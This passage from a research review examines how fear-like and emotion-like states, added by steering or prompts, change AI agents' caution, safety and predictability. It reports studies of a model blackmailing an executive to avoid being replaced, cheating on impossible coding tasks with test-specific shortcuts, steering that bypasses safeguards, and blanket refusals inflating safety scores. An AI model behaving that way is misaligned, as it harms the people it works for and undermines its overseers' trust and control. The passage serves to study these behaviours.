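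The result may not generalise, since it comes from one model and one small set of buildings. Zhou's version of the inspection system was also less accurate than the published system it imitated, choosing the correct tag for 40% of buildings rather than 66%. The published system had extra training in describing damage, so fear steering might affect its reports much less.

### Emotion and harmful requests

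Fear might also make a model more careful about requests that could hurt people. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* with a system called E-STEER, which describes emotions on three scales: *valence* (unpleasant to pleasant), *arousal* (calm to excited) and *dominance* (helpless to in control). Fear is usually low in valence, high in arousal and low in dominance.

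E-STEER uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers gave the model Qwen3-8B the same task with different emotion labels and noted which features changed. They could then turn those features up or down without mentioning emotion in the prompt.

The researchers tested safety with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and estimated how often the model's answers were harmful, biased or made up. The lowest risk on each scale was as follows.

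| Scale | Typical of fear | Safest setting | Reduction in risk from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Negative | −3 | 52.7% |
| Arousal | High | −3 | 21.7% |
| Dominance | Low | +6 | 68.3% |

The safest settings were mildly unpleasant, calm and in control, and fear matches only the first of these. The largest benefit came from high dominance, the opposite of fear's helplessness.

Even that benefit is hard to interpret. At high dominance, the model often replied with a generic "I cannot answer". HarmBench contains harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would look safe on it, even if it also refused harmless requests, such as how to kill weeds. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the steered model refused harmless requests, so we can't calculate d' or tell whether dominance improved the model's judgement or only made it refuse more.

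The paper reports similar trends on a second set of harmful requests and in another model, gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-20b was already very reluctant to produce harmful content, and highly excited or confident settings could bypass its safeguards. The same setting could therefore make one model safer and another more dangerous.

Choosing features at random reduced the differences between settings by 70.9%, which suggests that the emotion features mattered. But that check used a logical reasoning test, and the random features might have affected safety differently.

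Sun and colleagues also built an agent with separate modules for planning, deciding and carrying out plans, and gave it multi-step questions and research tasks. Its plans were most often workable when valence and arousal were slightly low. The agent produced 79.8% more workable plans with positive dominance than with negative dominance. An unpleasant or helpless state made the deciding module reject the agent's plans more often.

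When each scale was tested separately, the agent completed the most tasks at a valence of −3, an arousal of +3 and a dominance of +3, which improved success over neutral by 16.0%, 16.7% and 28.0% respectively. Fear matches the first two settings but has low dominance. A frightened agent might take a task seriously and then keep discarding good plans. The study didn't measure whether any setting prevented harmful actions, so its agent results concern competence more than caution.

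### Prompted and steered fear

A developer could also simply tell a model to act frightened. The gambling experiments by Tak and colleagues, mentioned earlier, compared this with steering. In one possible pair from their design, the model can take $20 for certain or a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. They modelled the choices as

probability of gambling = 1 / (1 + e^(−(τ × D + b)))

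where D is the gamble's average payoff minus the guaranteed sum. The number τ measures how strongly the choice depends on the payoffs, and b is a general bias towards or against gambling. They play roughly the same roles as discrimination and the criterion.

With τ = 2 and b = 0, the model takes the $55 gamble 98% of the time. If fear lowers b to −4, the model takes that gamble half the time, but 98% of the time it still takes a gamble worth $4 more than the guaranteed sum. If fear lowers b far enough, the model refuses every gamble on offer.

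Even a prompt asking for only mild fear had this last effect in Qwen3-4B. Steering gave the researchers more control. As they increased its strength, the model's choices gradually became less sensitive to larger gains. They modeled the utility of a gain x as x^ρ, and ρ fell from about 0.95 to 0.8. The $55 gamble is still slightly better than the guaranteed $20 when ρ is 0.95, but worse when it is 0.8.

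In gambles that could also lose money, the model became loss averse, and the weight it gave losses rose from about 1 to 1.5 times the weight it gave gains. At high strengths, however, its choices depended less on the payoffs, so τ fell as well as b.

The two methods also produced different written reasoning. Prompted models reasoned about what a frightened person would do, while steered models' own reasoning sounded frightened. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow under strong fear steering. It wrote repeatedly that it was shaking, lost track of the question and tried to decide which option was worse, then chose $100 today. The researchers had identified this steering strength as one that worked well for the model, so a setting that performs well on average can still produce confused decisions.

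Steering did not work better than prompting in every model. Prompted fear almost completely stopped Qwen3-8B from gambling, but in the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, prompts sometimes separated frightened choices from neutral ones more clearly than steering did. Models that answered without first writing out their reasoning often responded little to the payoffs even before an emotion was added, so a change in their gambling under fear is weak evidence of how they weigh risks.

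In the gambles without losses, the worst outcome was winning nothing, so a model that refused a good gamble only gave up money. These experiments show that fear can make a model avoid risk, but avoiding risk did not make anyone safer.

### Did any study find better discrimination?

None of the three studies shows that fear makes a language model better at recognising danger. In Zhou's study, no steering condition raised d', a measure of how well the model tells danger from safety, by more than 0.10, the minimum Zhou had set for a meaningful change. Sun and colleagues didn't collect the data needed to calculate d'. Tak and colleagues found that strong fear made choices less sensitive to payoffs, and the unsteered model already followed the average payoffs closely.

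System prompts can also make a model more likely to refuse requests, without any emotion. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 language models different system prompts and tested whether they refused harmful requests while answering harmless ones. They measured the tendency to refuse with c, where a lower value means a model refuses more readily. On average, c was 0.30 with instructions to refuse unsafe requests and 0.55 with instructions to answer directly where possible, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. More specific instructions made models more likely to refuse but did not reliably improve d', which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. That ability depended mainly on the model.

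Steering that doesn't involve emotion produces a similar pattern. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an action was warranted, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. Steering models towards acting lowered their criterion without significantly changing their sensitivity. They then trained models to imitate their own steered versions, which made the shift permanent. Accuracy improved in models that had been too reluctant to act and worsened in those that had been too quick to act. Training on the correct answers did raise sensitivity.

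Fear steering moved the criterion much further in Zhou's study than instructions did in Gupta and Tanwisuth's, but the tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison. Zhou didn't test a plain instruction to give a red tag when in doubt, so it is unclear whether one sentence in the prompt would have worked as well as the fear vector.

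## Can an affect-like state make a language model behave worse?

At worst, added fear made the models in these experiments turn down good gambles, condemn usable buildings or lose track of a question. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, reports more serious effects in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening its "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone and to cheat on programming tasks.

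### How the researchers found the vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral text. The resulting "afraid" vector captures how frightened characters differ from characters with other emotions, whereas Zhou's captured how frightening photographs differ from neutral ones.

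Zhou's study left open whether a model's own fear activity rises with danger. One of Anthropic's tests suggests that it does. In the test, a user said they had taken Tylenol, a painkiller that is toxic in large doses, and only the number of milligrams changed. The dose ranged from 500 to 16,000 mg, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active.

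In another version, the user feels great, has no pain left and wants more pills. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, but only in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. The user is cheerful, so the vector's activity didn't simply reflect the user's mood.

The vector's activity rises with expected harm, as a fear-like signal should. The test measured this activity, not the quality of the model's advice, so it gives no d' and doesn't show that the activity makes the advice safer.

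*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether such vectors represent emotions or only the words that usually surround them. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and now faces arrest is recognisably desperate even if it never uses the word "desperate". The paper represented each word by a fixed list of numbers, regardless of context, and averaging these lists was enough to identify the emotion in new stories. This weakens the evidence from stories, but word associations are a less convincing explanation of the Tylenol test, where the wording stays the same except for a number.

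### Emotion and preference

The researchers next tested whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. They had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

They then added an emotion vector while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tested, those whose natural activation best predicted the model's preferences also tended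 to change those preferences most when added.

The vectors therefore affect more than the tone of the model's writing. The list included unsafe activities, so a pleasant state could in principle make a harmful option more attractive.

### Blackmail

Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which a model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios, though the released version rarely does.

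The "desperate" vector first activated when the model read the executive pleading with a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It activated again as the model wrote its response, and peaked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. Activation returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

The researchers then steered the model to test whether these vectors influenced its decision. The first two rates in this table come from Goldenberg and Gross (2026), *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, and the other results come from Anthropic's summary.

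| Steering | Result |
|---|---|
| More desperate, less calm | Blackmail rose from 22% to 72% |
| Less desperate, more calm | Blackmail fell to 0% |
| Less nervous | Blackmail rose |
| Moderately angry | Blackmail rose |
| Strongly angry | The model exposed the affair to the whole company |

The anger result shows why a single measure of bad behaviour can mislead. A strongly angry model that exposes the affair can no longer use it for blackmail, so it could look safer on a count of blackmail attempts while still doing serious harm. Strong anger steering can also damage a model's output in general. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. Impaired reasoning, as well as anger, may therefore have contributed to the change in Claude's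 behaviour at high steering strength.

The "nervous" result is the best evidence here that a fear-like state can restrain a model. Anthropic suggests that reducing nervousness removed the model's hesitation. If so, suppressing every unpleasant state might remove a useful restraint along with the desperation.

The robot in Hyvärinen's example is penalised for being switched off, but this model was not. Its behaviour may come from human writing, in which desperate characters take extreme measures. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character in a novel that the model is writing. On that view, the blackmail rate depends partly on how much the test reads like a thriller. Imitated blackmail could still do as much damage as any other kind if the model had access to real email.

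### Cheating on impossible tasks

In the second case, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate method could, but it faced no threat of replacement. In one run, it found a mathematical property that all the test lists shared and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the tests passed.

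Steering the model towards desperation increased cheating, and steering it towards calm reduced it. Steering it away from calm increased cheating as much as steering it towards desperation, and filled its reasoning with capital letters and outbursts. With steering towards desperation, however, the reasoning sometimes stayed methodical and showed no sign of emotion.

In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave similar impossible tasks to a very small open model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, but used prompts instead of steering. After its first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages, each tested in 20 runs. Four of the messages are listed below.

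| Message | What it told the model | Runs with shortcut language | Runs admitting the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Give the most truthful general answer | 0 | 7 |
| Threat | The project will be cut if the tests fail | 2 | 2 |
| Urgency | The system is down and users are suffering | 3 | 3 |
| Pressure | A narrow shortcut is acceptable | 11 | 0 |

The pressure message is the least emotional of the last three, but it gives the model permission to cheat, while the calm message includes a request for honesty. The difference in their results may therefore have little to do with emotion, as Usman recognises. The measure is also crude, since it relies on a search for phrases such as "visible tests". Only three of the pressure runs passed all the visible tests while failing hidden ones.

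Steering avoids part of this problem because it leaves the instructions unchanged. Usman also tried steering, on four questions that offered a choice between an honest answer and a shortcut. Adding the "pressure" direction made the 2-billion-parameter version of the model choose the shortcut more often, but made the 0.8-billion-parameter version choose it less often. Jeong found that steering shifted emotion in the expected direction in all nine small models tested. So emotion can be steered in a fairly wide range of models, but the effect on cheating is less well established outside Claude.

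### A passing state

The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text the model is reading or about to write, rather than a lasting mood such as desperation. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, the "afraid" vector tracks the child's fear, and it may return to tracking Claude's own situation when the story ends.

The researchers compared activity at the end of a user's message with activity just before the reply. When a user expressed an emotion that the assistant shouldn't share, the two were only weakly related (r = 0.11). Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

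Earlier events can still matter. In one test, a married user says that things have been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both. Activity in the model's later layers differed between the two versions during the party description. The model can also use earlier parts of a conversation to reconstruct an emotional state without keeping one continuously active.

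The delivery robot's f could stay high for a day after a near-fall, but a language model's desperation can disappear within a few sentences and return at the next failure. Calming the model once at the start of a long task might therefore do little to prevent cheating later.

### Is this an emotion?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude has even "functional" emotions. They argue that emotions both help people interpret a situation and reorganise how they respond to it. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and creates a motive to escape, and these changes last for the whole episode.

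They accept that Claude does part of the first job, since it detects what is emotionally significant in a conversation. But they point out that the same human emotion looks different in brain scans from one person or occasion to another, so they think a consistent "afraid" vector looks more like a learned concept of fear. One weakness in this argument is that the researchers built each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, which would produce a single vector even if the individual cases varied a lot.

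Their objection about the second job is stronger. Anthropic showed that the vectors change what Claude writes and chooses, but not that they narrow its attention, speed up its decisions or cause a lasting change in its motivation. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the model couldn't reorganise itself in this way, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure.

That last step is less convincing. A model can write a long or short chain of reasoning before it acts, even if every word takes the same amount of computation. Its activations also affect which earlier words it draws on. Researchers could test whether adding a fear-like signal makes a model reason less before acting or focus more on threatening passages. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept such evidence.

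*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise concludes that the best current evidence is for emotion *concepts*, not complete artificial emotions. Neither paper gives a reason to doubt the steering results. A desperation concept that raises the blackmail rate from 22% to 72% is a safety problem whether or not psychologists would call it an emotion. The critique matters more for prediction, because a "frightened" model may not do everything a frightened person does.

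### Anxiety from a prompt

Researchers tried to make language models anxious before they could steer the models' internal states. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave 12 models a psychiatric questionnaire and kept the six that answered consistently. All six scored higher after reading a text about something that causes anxiety than after reading a neutral text.

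They then tested the models for social bias. One question described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. In all but two of the six models, GPT-4 and Claude-1, the texts that produced higher anxiety scores also tended to produce more biased answers.

But neutral texts increased bias too. In an analysis that took questionnaire scores into account, the odds of a biased answer were about 1.9 times as high with an anxious text as with no text, and about 2.0 times as high with a neutral text. Much of the effect may therefore come from putting any unrelated passage before the question.

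Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), repeated the questionnaire part with GPT-4, using a scale from 20 to 80. Its average score was 30.8 at first, 67.8 after first-person accounts of traumatic events, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed those accounts. Neutral texts had much weaker effects in both directions.

These scores are hard to interpret. If a model reads a soldier's account of an attack and then rates the statement "I am tense", it may answer as the soldier. The study also measured only questionnaire answers, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 made worse decisions when its score was high.

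In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models imagine a scene that would cause anxiety, anger, sadness or happiness, without naming the emotion, and then play the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that tests decision-making. The models' own ratings of the scenes roughly matched the intended emotions. On average, though, emotion made no significant difference to how well they played.

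Anger changed how some models played, but it didn't consistently make them play better or worse. After a bad start, GPT-oss-20b was slower to move to the good decks when angry. With one simple way of running the game, an angry Qwen2.5-7B settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier than a neutral one, while an angry GPT-oss-20b settled later.

The average result fits what Anthropic found about passing states. An imagined scene may have little influence once the model is reading about wins and losses, whereas Anthropic's steering acted during the decision itself. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) also finds that adding a fixed emotional opening to a prompt usually changes accuracy only slightly, and the change depends on the task and the model. Strong effects from steering therefore don't imply that an upset user could easily push a model into misconduct.

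### What is the fear about?

The "afraid" vector in the Tylenol test responded to possible harm to the user, while desperation in the blackmail and coding tests concerned the model's own replacement or failure. No study has cleanly compared these two kinds of distress, but they could easily have opposite effects.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a crowded landing. Pushing through carries a 2% chance of knocking someone over, and waiting carries a 50% chance of delivering late. With a weight of 100 on hurting someone and 6 on being late, pushing through scores 2 for expected harm to people and waiting scores 3 for expected failure. The robot chooses the lower score and pushes through. If its designer triples the weight on hurting people, pushing through scores 6 and the robot waits. If the designer instead triples the weight on being late, waiting scores 9 and the robot still pushes through,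 now by a wider margin. Both changes make the robot more "fearful", but only the first makes it safer for people.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied distress about failure in isolation. They gave models tasks, including impossible number puzzles, and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. A second model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. Google's Gemma 27B scored at least 5 in more than 70% of eight-turn conversations, and some of its responses degenerated into apologies and incoherent shouting. Models outside the Gemma and Gemini families reached that level less than 1% of the time.

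This distress did nothing to protect anyone, since only a puzzle was at stake. It also seems easy to remove. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer the calm response over the frustrated one in 280 pairs. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Those tests don't measure caution, so the training may also have weakened a useful concern about harm.

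Concern about the action itself may work differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report on a later model, describes an internal feature that represents unsafe and risky code. In one test, the model was searching for login credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Moderately strengthening the feature made it more likely to call the task unsafe and refuse. In some other tests, moderate strengthening made the forbidden action more likely, and refusals predominated only at higher strengths.

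Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the idea of breaking a rule and a negative judgement of it. On this account, weak activation brings up the idea, while strong activation triggers something like guilt. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represented unpleasant, intense emotions, but the similarity was weak (at most 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction).

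Calm can also make a model behave worse. According to besthub.dev's *Inside Claude Mythos*, a secondhand summary of the research on that model, steering it towards peaceful states made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. If the summary is right, calm made Sonnet 4.5 safer when the risk came from desperation, but made Mythos Preview less safe when the risk came from carelessness. Sun and colleagues' finding that a mildly unpleasant state reduced harmful answers also suggests that some negative states can be useful.

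These comparisons change both the emotion and its object, since "desperate", "nervous" and "afraid" are different vectors. A better experiment would add the same "afraid" vector to two versions of one task, one where a mistake would injure a user and one where it would get the model replaced. If the vector made the model more careful in the first version and more willing to cheat in the second, the object of the fear would explain the difference.

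## Does a fear-like state make an agent harder to predict?

Anthropic's steering made Claude far more likely to resort to blackmail without changing the emails it read, so an observer who saw only the emails would have made the same forecast with or without steering. A fear-like signal can mislead an observer if it carries over from events the observer didn't see, switches behaviour at a sharp threshold, or changes what the agent experiences next. The method used to add the signal may also disturb the agent in ways unrelated to danger.

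### Fear that outlasts the scare

Suppose the delivery robot's fear variable, f, falls by 10% at each step, and the robot will not move while f exceeds 0.3. A trolley swerves in front of it and sets f to 1. After eleven steps f is 0.314, and after twelve it is 0.282. The robot therefore stays still for eleven steps after the scare, although the corridor looks exactly as it did before.

If a scare comes every 50 steps and the corridor looks the same on the other 49, the robot refuses to move on 11 of those 49 steps and moves on 38. A cleaner who sees only the corridor does best by always predicting that the robot will move, which is right 78% of the time but misses every refusal. A technician who can read f and knows the rule is right every time, as is a colleague who can't read f but saw the trolley and counts the steps.

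The running record that a CVaR agent keeps would mislead the cleaner in the same way.

### A language model with a lasting mood

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a language-model agent this kind of memory. A program outside the model stored its valence, arousal and dominance, and put the current values into the prompt at every turn. A fixed word list estimated the emotion in the latest exchange, and the stored state moved towards that estimate with some inertia, μ:

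new velocity = μ × old velocity + (1 − μ) × (estimate − state)

new state = state + new velocity

Suppose valence starts at 0 and the user is hostile for two turns (an estimate of −1), then neutral (0). With μ = 0.8, valence is −0.52 when the hostility ends and drops to −0.67 before it starts to recover. With μ = 0.95, valence is only about −0.15 when the hostility ends, but it keeps falling for five more turns, to −0.38, so the agent's mood would keep getting worse after the user had stopped being hostile.

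The experiment used one scripted 25-turn conversation about philosophy, which became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan ran it five times in each of four conditions and measured the turn at which valence became positive again after its lowest point. The other measure was *hysteresis*, the area between valence's path down and its path back up, which is larger when the state depends more on its past.

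| Condition | Runs that recovered | Recovery turn | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored state | 0 of 5 | None | 0 |
| Stored state, μ = 0 | 5 of 5 | 14 | 4.36 |
| Stored state, μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 14 | 6.85 |
| Stored state, μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | None | 21.19 |

The agent without a stored state "failed" to recover mainly because its valence stayed near zero throughout. The first two rows are also a poor test of memory. When μ is 0, the formula sets the state equal to the latest estimate, so the main change between those rows was that the model could now read its own state. The other rows are more informative. Raising μ from 0.8 to 0.95 tripled the hysteresis, and the agent's valence was still negative when the conversation ended.

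Runs with different random seeds gave almost identical results, so someone with the transcript and the update rule could forecast the agent's state well. Someone who joined at turn 20, however, would find a gloomy agent in a friendly conversation. These results describe the stored numbers, not the agent's decisions, and Subaharan didn't ask anyone to forecast the agent's replies.

### Sharp thresholds

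The robot's refusal rule can also make the technician's forecast wrong. Suppose the reading of f may be off by up to 0.02. The true value is 0.314 at step 11 and 0.282 at step 12, so at both steps the reading could fall on the wrong side of the 0.3 threshold and reverse the forecast. At every other step, an error of that size wouldn't change the forecast.

A designer could avoid this by making the robot slow down in proportion to f instead of stopping. An error of 0.02 in f would then shift the forecast speed by only 2% of the robot's top speed. Like the stopping rule, the thresholds in Sanchez and colleagues' street simulation caused abrupt changes, since a slightly closer match to a dangerous example switched on the penalty.

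### When fear changes what happens next

So far we have assumed that f falls with time. Suppose instead that it falls only when the robot moves and nothing bad happens. After one scare the robot stops moving, so f never falls and the robot never moves again. If two robots with identical code start the day in the same corridor and a trolley swerves in front of one of them, that one could end the day stuck while the other is still working. An observer would therefore have to predict the trolley's movements to predict whether a robot will get stuck.

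The constrained agents described earlier have a slower version of this loop in λ, the penalty weight that enforces their cost limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. The agent keeps breaking the limit if λ adjusts too slowly, and becomes overly conservative if λ adjusts too aggressively.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain why the penalty weight tends to swing. The usual rule adds each stage's excess cost to the weight, so the weight is a running total of past violations and lags behind current ones. Borrowing from industrial controllers, they add a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising.

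In a simplified example, the cost limit is 25. At each training stage, pursuing reward raises the cost by 10 and the penalty lowers it by λ. In the damped version, λ is the running total plus half the current excess.

| Stage | Cost, undamped | λ, undamped | Cost, damped | λ, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 23.8 | 3.8 |
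| 4 | 25 | 0 | 28.1 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 35 | 0 | 27.2 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 35 | 10 | 24.5 | 12.7 |

Without damping, the weight is still at its maximum when the cost falls back to the limit of 25, so it pushes the cost far below it. By the time the cost climbs back to 25, the weight is 0, so the cost overshoots and the cycle repeats forever. With damping, the weight responds immediately to the current excess and falls sooner, so the swings die away.

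In simulated robot tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that the term for the current excess removed most of the oscillation while keeping reward high. Making the running total react much faster also steadied the cost, but it made the weight swing between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

Other researchers have had less success with damping. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between damped and ordinary weights, even after a lot of tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, say that damping works only with carefully chosen settings, which rarely transfer between tasks. Their controller, which also estimates and compensates for disturbances such as those from a changing policy, cut violations by up to 74%.

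In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) found that if the policy stays fixed, the standard formula's ideal weight jumps from zero just below the cost limit to the maximum just above it. They replaced this jump with a smooth response that can begin before the agent reaches the limit. The share of training updates that broke the limit fell from 38.7% to 6.7% in a task with a simulated four-legged robot, and from 41.7% to 13.0% in a task with a two-legged one. Starting early explains only part of this drop, because a version with a fixed early start still broke the limit in 24.8% of updates with the four-legged robot.

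The weight changed about ten times as much per update, on average, under the new method as under the ordinary rule, even though the cost crossed the limit less often. The weight's movement was therefore a misleading guide to which agent was steadier.

Some designers give each situation its own penalty weight, which is closer to a fear of particular places. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), networks that learn these weights can penalise safe areas near a hazard too heavily. They can also lose valid penalties as the policy changes, much as Lipton and colleagues' deep Q-network forgot past catastrophes.

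All these swings happen during training. A policy frozen afterward no longer changes, but its caution depends on when training stopped. In the undamped example, stopping at stage 3 produces a robot with a cost of 15, while stopping at stage 5 produces one with a cost of 35.

### Noise from the intervention

Steering can make a language model harder to predict even if the added emotion has a consistent meaning. Sun and colleagues point out that a model's activations differ between tasks, so the same small push can make its output unstable in one task and have almost no effect in another, so they scaled each push to the size of the activations.

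The researchers switched off random sampling in the main language-model experiments, so the same prompt and the same push toward fear should give the same answer every time. An observer who knew only that the researchers had added "a little fear" would still struggle to predict how the model would behave on a new task.

Some of the change has nothing to do with emotion, because the random features and vectors that researchers used as controls had small effects too. To measure how much unpredictability comes from fear, an engineer has to subtract these effects.

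A moderate push often worked best, and a stronger one made performance worse. The effects were larger in agents than in reasoning tasks with a single answer. Across the valence settings, the gap between the best and worst success rates was 145% of the average for the agent and 71% for the reasoning tasks. This comparison is only rough because the tasks were different. Sun and colleagues think that emotional biases accumulate over a chain of decisions.

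An agent's plan is less useful for predicting its behavior if the agent keeps revising it. Sun and colleagues' agent revised its plans 37.6% less often with positive dominance than with negative dominance, so the helplessness typical of fear would make plans less reliable predictors. But moderately high arousal, which is also typical of fear, cut revisions by 46.0% compared with neutral. An agent in a fear-like state might therefore stick to its plans either more or less than a calm one.

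### Training an agent to be predictable

A designer can also reward predictability directly. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, measure it with *entropy*, the average uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a two-headed coin has none. The *entropy rate* is the average uncertainty that remains about an agent's next state for someone who knows its past states. Their agents maximise

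reward − k × entropy rate

where a larger k makes predictability more important. They tested this on a simulated motorway that rewards cars for speed and penalises collisions. PPO, the standard learner in this table, has no predictability term.

| Agent | Reward per episode | Steps per episode | Reward per step | Average speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18.88 | 24.4 | 0.77 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
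| k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.6 | 0.74 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| k = 1 | 20.89 | 29.6 | 0.71 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities such as position, but lower entropy still means more predictable behaviour. The predictable cars slowed down and stopped overtaking. At k = 1, reward per step fell by about 9%, but the cars stayed on the road longer and earned 11% more per episode. Predictability won't preserve total reward everywhere, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues accept that avoiding uncertain behaviour may stop an agent from learning the best policy.

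On a roundabout, the agents became predictable in a different way, by driving at a constant high speed. They crossed as fast as possible because the roundabout was the hardest part of the road to forecast. An agent can therefore become more predictable without becoming more careful.

A fear-like signal that rises with uncertainty, like the one in the driving system SAGE, might similarly push the agent away from situations that its own models can't forecast, whether or not those situations are dangerous.

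The forecaster in these experiments was a learned model with access to the state of the simulation, not a person. That matters for the robot with decaying fear, whose next action between scares has an entropy of zero for the technician, who can read its fear variable f, and about 0.77 bits for the cleaner, who can't. Training might therefore make an agent perfectly predictable by a measure that includes f, while the people around it still find it hard to predict.

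### Cautious agents can be easier to forecast

Fear could make an agent *more* predictable, as the slow cars on the motorway suggest. An agent that mostly stops, slows down or refuses takes fewer kinds of action, so its behaviour is easier to predict.

We can check this with the five hypothetical robots from the first section. Suppose an observer knows how often each robot stops at stairwells and at doormats, knows which one it is approaching, and always predicts its more common response there.

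| Robot | Stops in 200 approaches | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 70% |
| Better discrimination | 100 | 90% |
| Lower criterion | 149 | 74.5% |
| Added noise | 100 | 64% |
| Lower criterion and noise | 149 | 74.5% |

The more cautious robot, which has the lower criterion, is easier to forecast than the original, though it is no better at recognising stairs. Noise makes the original robot harder to forecast but does not change forecast accuracy for the more cautious one. If a fear-like signal both lowered the criterion and added noise, forecasts would improve from 70% to 74.5%. An engineer might then wrongly conclude that the signal had made the robot's behaviour more regular, because the extra caution would mask the noise.

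The advantage may also disappear in unfamiliar conditions. Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer's record includes every possible action at least occasionally. They also show that an observer can more easily rule out actions in a new setting if that setting's conditions were common in the record. A robot that nearly always stops leaves little evidence of what it does when it moves. If someone fences off the stairs and f drops, observers may have almost no data for predicting the robot's actions.

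### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have matched agents for average caution and then compared how well people predict them. Such an experiment could use three robots that each refuse to move on 22% of steps. One refuses whenever the scene in front of it looks dangerous enough, one has the decaying fear variable, and one refuses at random. Volunteers would watch each robot and estimate the probability that it will refuse at the next step. Some would see only the current scene, some would also see the previous 20 steps, and some would see the current scene and the value of the fear variable.

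If the scenes all looked alike, volunteers who saw only the scenes could predict either the fearful robot or the random one correctly at most about 78% of the time. Seeing f as well could raise this to 100% for the fearful robot but wouldn't help with the random one. The experiment would therefore distinguish a hidden state from noise, which look the same from the scene alone.

Research on explanations already has a suitable measure, *simulatability*. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how well someone can predict a system's outputs when given its explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calculates it as forecasting accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. In the ideal case above, f would score 22 points for the fearful robot and 0 for the random one.

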